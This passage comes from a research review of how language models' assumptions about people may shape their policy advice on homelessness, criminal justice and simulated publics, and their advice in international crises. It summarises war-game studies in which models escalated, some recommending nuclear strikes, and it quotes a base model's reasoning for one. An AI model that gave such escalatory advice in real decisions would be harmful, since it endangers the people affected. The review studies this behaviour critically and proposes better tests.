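Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They asked for essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical incidents, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged the work without being told what was at stake. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct plea for effort won 76.8 per cent against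 work on the same task without the plea, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it.

These preferences evidently do not act as incentives, but they could still affect a model's advice, which the experiment did not test. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations followed their preferences. A model that ranks the death penalty near the bottom may well advise a legislator against it, even though the prospect of abolishing it would not improve the model's essays.

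### Recommendations on homelessness

In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to recommend policies on homelessness in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana. Each of the 160 scenarios offered four options, and a typical dilemma was whether to put medical outreach or job training first. Most pairs of models made the same first choice 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Granite 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, agreed with the others less often.

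The models agreed much less about how to rank all four options, even though they gave similar reasons. A researcher who read only the reasons could therefore miss differences in what the models would recommend. The options differed mainly in which need they met, such as health or social belonging, so a model could choose between them without deciding whether homeless people would misuse help given without conditions.

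Allocating scarce housing requires more specific judgements about people. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two homeless households in St Louis should get long-term housing with support, while the other got emergency shelter. Priority can go to the household more likely to become homeless again, because it needs more help, or to the one less likely to, because it has better prospects.

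In one version, the model first predicted how each household would fare and then chose between them. This comes close to measuring an assumption and a decision together, though the predictions are about particular households, not people in general. In a related task, the models ranked whole lists of households by priority. The rankings were extremely inconsistent between models and even between runs of the same model. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the existing scoring systems did. Pokharel and colleagues argue that such models are not ready to replace caseworkers. The inconsistency also makes it hard to attribute any settled view of homeless people to the models.

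### Judgements in criminal cases

Studies that give models criminal cases have mostly tested legal judgement and bias. In *Judge AI* (2026), models decided a war-crimes case that researchers had earlier given to American federal judges and to law students. How sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not the models. A model could produce this result just by applying the law, whatever view it holds on whether criminals can change.

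*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models showed a weaker halo effect than people but a stronger tendency to regard victims as especially virtuous. That might make a model harsher towards an offender even if it had no particular view of offenders.

Remorse is more relevant to a theory of character. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), jurors simulated by language models and 12 American volunteers chose a charge before and after reading a statement from the defendant. The volunteers tended to choose a more serious charge afterwards, and both groups often treated remorse as evidence of guilt. That is reasonable for a jury deciding what the defendant did. A parole board has to judge whether he will do it again, so a model's response to remorse in that setting would be better evidence of whether it treats people as able to change.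 People who hold an entity theory tend to choose retribution over rehabilitation, but these studies do not show whether the same is true of models.

### Assumptions built into simulated citizens

A model's assumptions can also affect policy when officials use it to simulate the public. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had five models play 104 invented people, who rated how willing they were to do things like volunteer or recycle. The researchers then introduced rules with penalties, financial incentives, moral appeals or information about what others were doing. Rules and penalties raised willingness most consistently. Financial incentives worked well on the 54 real participants but had mixed effects on the simulated ones. An official who relied on the simulation might therefore choose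 penalties when payments would have worked.

*Law in Silico* (2025) simulated crime with Qwen2.5-72B and found that theft, assault and prostitution all became less common as the prompt described harsher legal consequences. This is poor evidence that longer sentences would deter real crime, because the prompt drew attention to the punishment, whereas a real thief may not know the penalty or expect to be caught.

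Le Coz and colleagues used a language model in a similar role. To compare the effects of policies in Barcelona, they had it adjust the rules for how simulated homeless people behaved under each one. An assumption in the model that people would use a new service responsibly could by itself make the service look successful in the simulation.

### Separating political leaning from assumptions about people

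No published study appears to measure both a language model's view of human nature and its policy advice. Without such a study, political leaning is at least as good an explanation as a view of human nature for the policy preferences Zhou and Ackerman found. Several models also ranked a Green New Deal or a plan to phase out coal near the top, and one ranked a ban on end-to-end encryption near the bottom. Most of these preferences lean left by American standards, and no single assumption about people explains them all. A model's opposition to the death penalty could reflect an assumption that murderers can reform, but it could also reflect an assumption that the state should never kill or that courts make mistakes.

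Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about policies on which the explanations lead to different advice. A model that leans left might recommend light checks on people claiming benefits and strict checks on wealthy taxpayers, and a model that leans right might recommend the reverse. A model that assumes most people cheat when they can should recommend strict checks on both. Researchers would also have to ask the model how many people in each group cheat, in case it expects one group to be more honest.

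The grant example could also serve as a test. Researchers could give a model all the costs but not the share of honest applicants, then raise the cost of checking until the model recommends trusting applicants instead. If each honest applicant who gives up still means a $500 loss, a model that switches at $20 per application is acting as if about 87 per cent of applicants are honest, while one that switches only at $200 is acting as if about 55 per cent are.

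Researchers could ask the same model, in separate conversations, to estimate the share of honest applicants and to complete Wrightsman's scale. If it estimates that 87 per cent are honest but still recommends checks at $200, something other than its view of people must be affecting the advice, such as a tendency to give extra weight to preventing fraud or to recommend caution in general. Researchers could then state in the request that 60 or 90 per cent of applicants are honest, and see whether the recommendation changes when it should.

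## Advice to governments in an international crisis

No court can prosecute rival governments for lying, as it could people who lied on a grant application, so advice in an international crisis depends heavily on what the adviser expects the other side to do. Theorists of international politics disagree about what that expectation should be based on. The classical realist Hans Morgenthau traced conflict to a drive for power in human nature. Kenneth Waltz, a later realist, blamed the absence of any authority that can enforce cooperation, which forces states to protect themselves whatever their leaders are like. Institutionalists are more hopeful, because agreements can help states share information and deter cheating. An adviser who expects a rival to arm may therefore have a low opinion of human nature, or may only think that the rival's situation pushes it to arm.

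In a simulated crisis, researchers can record the action a model recommends, its forecast of what the rival will do, and its reasons. Only the forecast is direct evidence of how the model expects others to behave, because opposite expectations can lead to the same action. In the repeated games studied in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), where each player cooperates or defects, the model usually defected whether it believed its opponent would always defect or always cooperate.

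### How often models escalate

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran simulations in which eight copies of one model each governed an invented nation for 14 days. Their options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored each one with the formula

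score = 2ˣ − 4,

where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear attack. A conciliatory act therefore scores −2 and a nuclear attack 60. A nation's score for the day is the sum over its actions. The table shows the results when the simulation began without a conflict.

| Model | Average daily score | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
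| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4's base model | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama 2, although it never used violence. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and many small acts of posturing can add up to a higher score than a few attacks. The base model's nuclear strikes are also hard to interpret. It had not been trained to follow instructions, and a model that picked at random from its 27 actions would choose each one almost 4 per cent of the time.

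Human experts escalate too. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts playing in 48 teams. The players advised the American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. They first recommended rules for firing at Chinese vessels, then recommended a response after an American AI-controlled weapon killed members of China's maritime militia. GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about equally often. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

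After choosing a de-escalatory action in the first round, expert teams acted aggressively in the second 65 per cent of the time. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. But the researchers classed every second-round option as aggressive except diplomacy and economic incentives. Gathering intelligence and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" both counted, so even a cautious team could easily be classed as aggressive.

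Newer models escalated much further in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led rival nuclear powers, and each turn both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

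GPT-5.2 looked far more restrained when it answered one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave it and seven other models 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. In these crises, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. These rates are per decision and Payne's are per game, so they are not directly comparable, but GPT-5.2's answers to single questions are a poor guide to how it plays a long game.

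The answers also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single recommendation is therefore poor evidence that a model has any settled expectation about rivals.

### Advice to different countries

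Advice also depends on which government is asking. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested seven models on 400 scenarios involving real countries. When the only choice was whether to use force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force more than half the time for the United States and Britain. No model did so for China, India or Russia.

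In the nuclear benchmark, by contrast, the models were least likely to recommend nuclear threats or strikes when advising the United States (about 10 per cent of answers), compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 31 per cent for North Korea.

A general assumption that governments are hostile can't explain these differences, since it would apply equally to every country's rivals. In the 2025 benchmark, the rival often changed along with the country asking for advice. For instance, the United States might face Mexico in a border dispute while China faced Russia. The nuclear benchmark changed only the country being advised, so its differences must come from what the models associate with that country. Those associations may include knowledge of the country's policies. In a closely read sample of answers, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its commitment not to use nuclear weapons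 first.

### Forecasts of the rival's next move

Of these five studies, only Payne's asked models what the rival would do.

| Study | Action | Forecast of the rival | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Several a day for 14 days | None | Private reasoning before each choice |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Two rounds of advice | None | Simulated discussion among advisers |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2025 | One choice per scenario | None | None requested |
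| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | One choice per scenario | None | Short explanation |
| Payne | One per turn, plus a public signal | Next move, with a level of confidence | Private assessment and explanation |

Payne had each model assess the situation, predict the rival's next move and then choose its own move. He placed the options on a scale the models did not see, with all-out conventional war at 100, a tactical nuclear strike at 450 and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities at 1,000. In the next table, the bias is the rival's actual move minus the predicted one, so a positive number means the model underestimated the rival's aggression.

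| Model | Average size of error | Bias | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |

These results suggest that GPT-5.2 was too optimistic about its rivals and Gemini too pessimistic, while Claude was about right on average. But a few large misses can skew these averages. GPT-5.2's worst underestimates alone contributed at least 0.11 × 200 = 22 points to its bias of 43, so its typical forecast was less optimistic than its average.

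The models also faced different opponents. Claude and Gemini often played against GPT-5.2, which seldom escalated far in games without a deadline, while GPT-5.2 played mostly against the two of them. Even if all three had made the same forecasts about each opponent, GPT-5.2 would probably have looked the most optimistic, because its opponents were more aggressive.

Inferring a model's view of human nature from these forecasts is harder still. The rival leaders were supposed to be people, but other models made their decisions, so a model that predicted Claude well might be badly wrong about a human president. The briefings also described each leader's character, and a forecast of aggression may simply follow from that description. One side read that the opposing leader was erratic and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and the other read that its opponent was obsessed with credibility.

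The games show that a model may escalate because it predicts that its opponent will show restraint. In Payne's account, opponents attacked GPT-5.2 because they predicted it would not retaliate. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. In one of those wins, Claude was close to victory and predicted that GPT-5.2 would do no more than stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's major cities and won.

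### The reasons models give

A model's reasons may sound like a theory of how others behave without containing one. In one of the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a nation that had just acquired nuclear weapons. Its stated aims were to remove the threat and establish dominance in the region, but the published passage includes no estimate of how likely the other nation was to attack. GPT-4's base model once justified a nuclear strike with "We have it! Let's use it", which contains no view of the other side.

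Some of the reasons models give for their decisions repeat what they read in their briefing. When Claude led a rising power in one of Payne's games, it argued that it had to press its advantage because the opportunity might not come again, a point taken from the scenario. Models leading declining powers argued that they could not risk looking weak, which was also in their briefing.

GPT-5.2's explanation of Claude's behaviour is more revealing. When little was at stake, Claude usually did what it had announced, but it went further in 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious moves. GPT-5.2 put this down to poor self-knowledge or a lack of control. Payne calls this projection, meaning that GPT-5.2 valued consistency and did not consider that a rival might break its word on purpose. That would be an implicit theory of how others think. However, the prompt asked each model to rate how well its opponent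 understood itself, which invites an answer about the opponent's failings.

### Escalation without an expectation of hostility

The way a crisis is described can change a model's advice without changing its view of the rival. As with the town's grants, the best policy depends on the harm each mistake would do as well as the chance of attack. If mobilising an army means a loss of 10 and being unprepared for an attack means a loss of 40, a government should mobilise when the chance of attack is above 25 per cent. If the briefing says that the nation will be destroyed, and the loss from being unprepared rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. A model that puts the chance at 5 per cent should advise waiting in the first case and mobilising in the second.

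One of Payne's scenarios raises the stakes in this way by stating that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". It also states that the enemy is about to strike, which changes the likely forecast. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions increased recommendations of nuclear threats or strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

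Telling a language model to avoid escalation can backfire. Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often when the briefing included these priorities, perhaps because it gave protecting personnel more weight than avoiding escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not become more likely to fire.

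The rules of a game can also reward escalation. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, so conceding meant losing territory even to a peaceful rival, which may be why no model ever did it. Rivera and colleagues gave some nations the goal of changing the world order and others the goal of preserving it, which put them in conflict from the start. Assigned roles don't always matter, though. Describing every member of an advisory team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the advice in the Taiwan crisis.

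A short list of options can make a model look more aggressive or more distrustful than it is. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the alternative was doing nothing forceful, but mostly chose threats when they were available. In the nuclear benchmark, GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected about 70 per cent of arms-control agreements, but this may overstate their distrust of other governments. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. An adviser who wants inspections before signing a treaty is cautious but still willing to cooperate.

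*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), a study of simulated social groups, suggests that a threatening situation can matter more than a low opinion of the other side. Simulated people used more hateful language when the researchers introduced threats to their group, but the degree of their earlier bias against the other group did not significantly predict it. The simulated conflicts were between social groups, not states, but if a similar pattern appeared in a crisis simulation, hostile behaviour would not require a hostile view of people.

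### Measuring the expectation and then changing it

Lamparth and colleagues came closest to changing what models expect of a rival. In some games, American intelligence reported a secret speech in which China's leader said the time was right for unification with Taiwan. In others, China called for calm and its vessels withdrew. The experts and all three models responded differently to the two versions. But in the first version, China had also moved to take control of Taiwan's airspace. A model might respond to that move without changing its view of what China would do next, and the researchers did not ask for a forecast.

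A better test would keep the crisis, the armed forces, the stakes and the options the same. Researchers would first ask the model how likely the rival is to pull back if the government pulls back, and how likely if it mobilises. Payne's single forecast of the next move doesn't show whether the rival would return a concession or exploit it, and realists and their critics disagree about which to expect. In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask what the government should do, with conditional offers among the options. They would repeat each question many times.

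They would then change only the rival's record in earlier disputes, so that it exploited concessions instead of returning them, and ask both questions again. With an open model, they could also steer its expectations directly, as Sun and Zhang did for generosity. If the advice changes with the forecasts, the model's expectations are probably influencing the advice.

To test whether a model's expectation of a rival government reflects its view of people, researchers could replace the government with an automated defence system that has the same record, much as *Social Priors* compared a person with a random device. A model with a low opinion of people should recommend more caution towards the government than towards the automated system.
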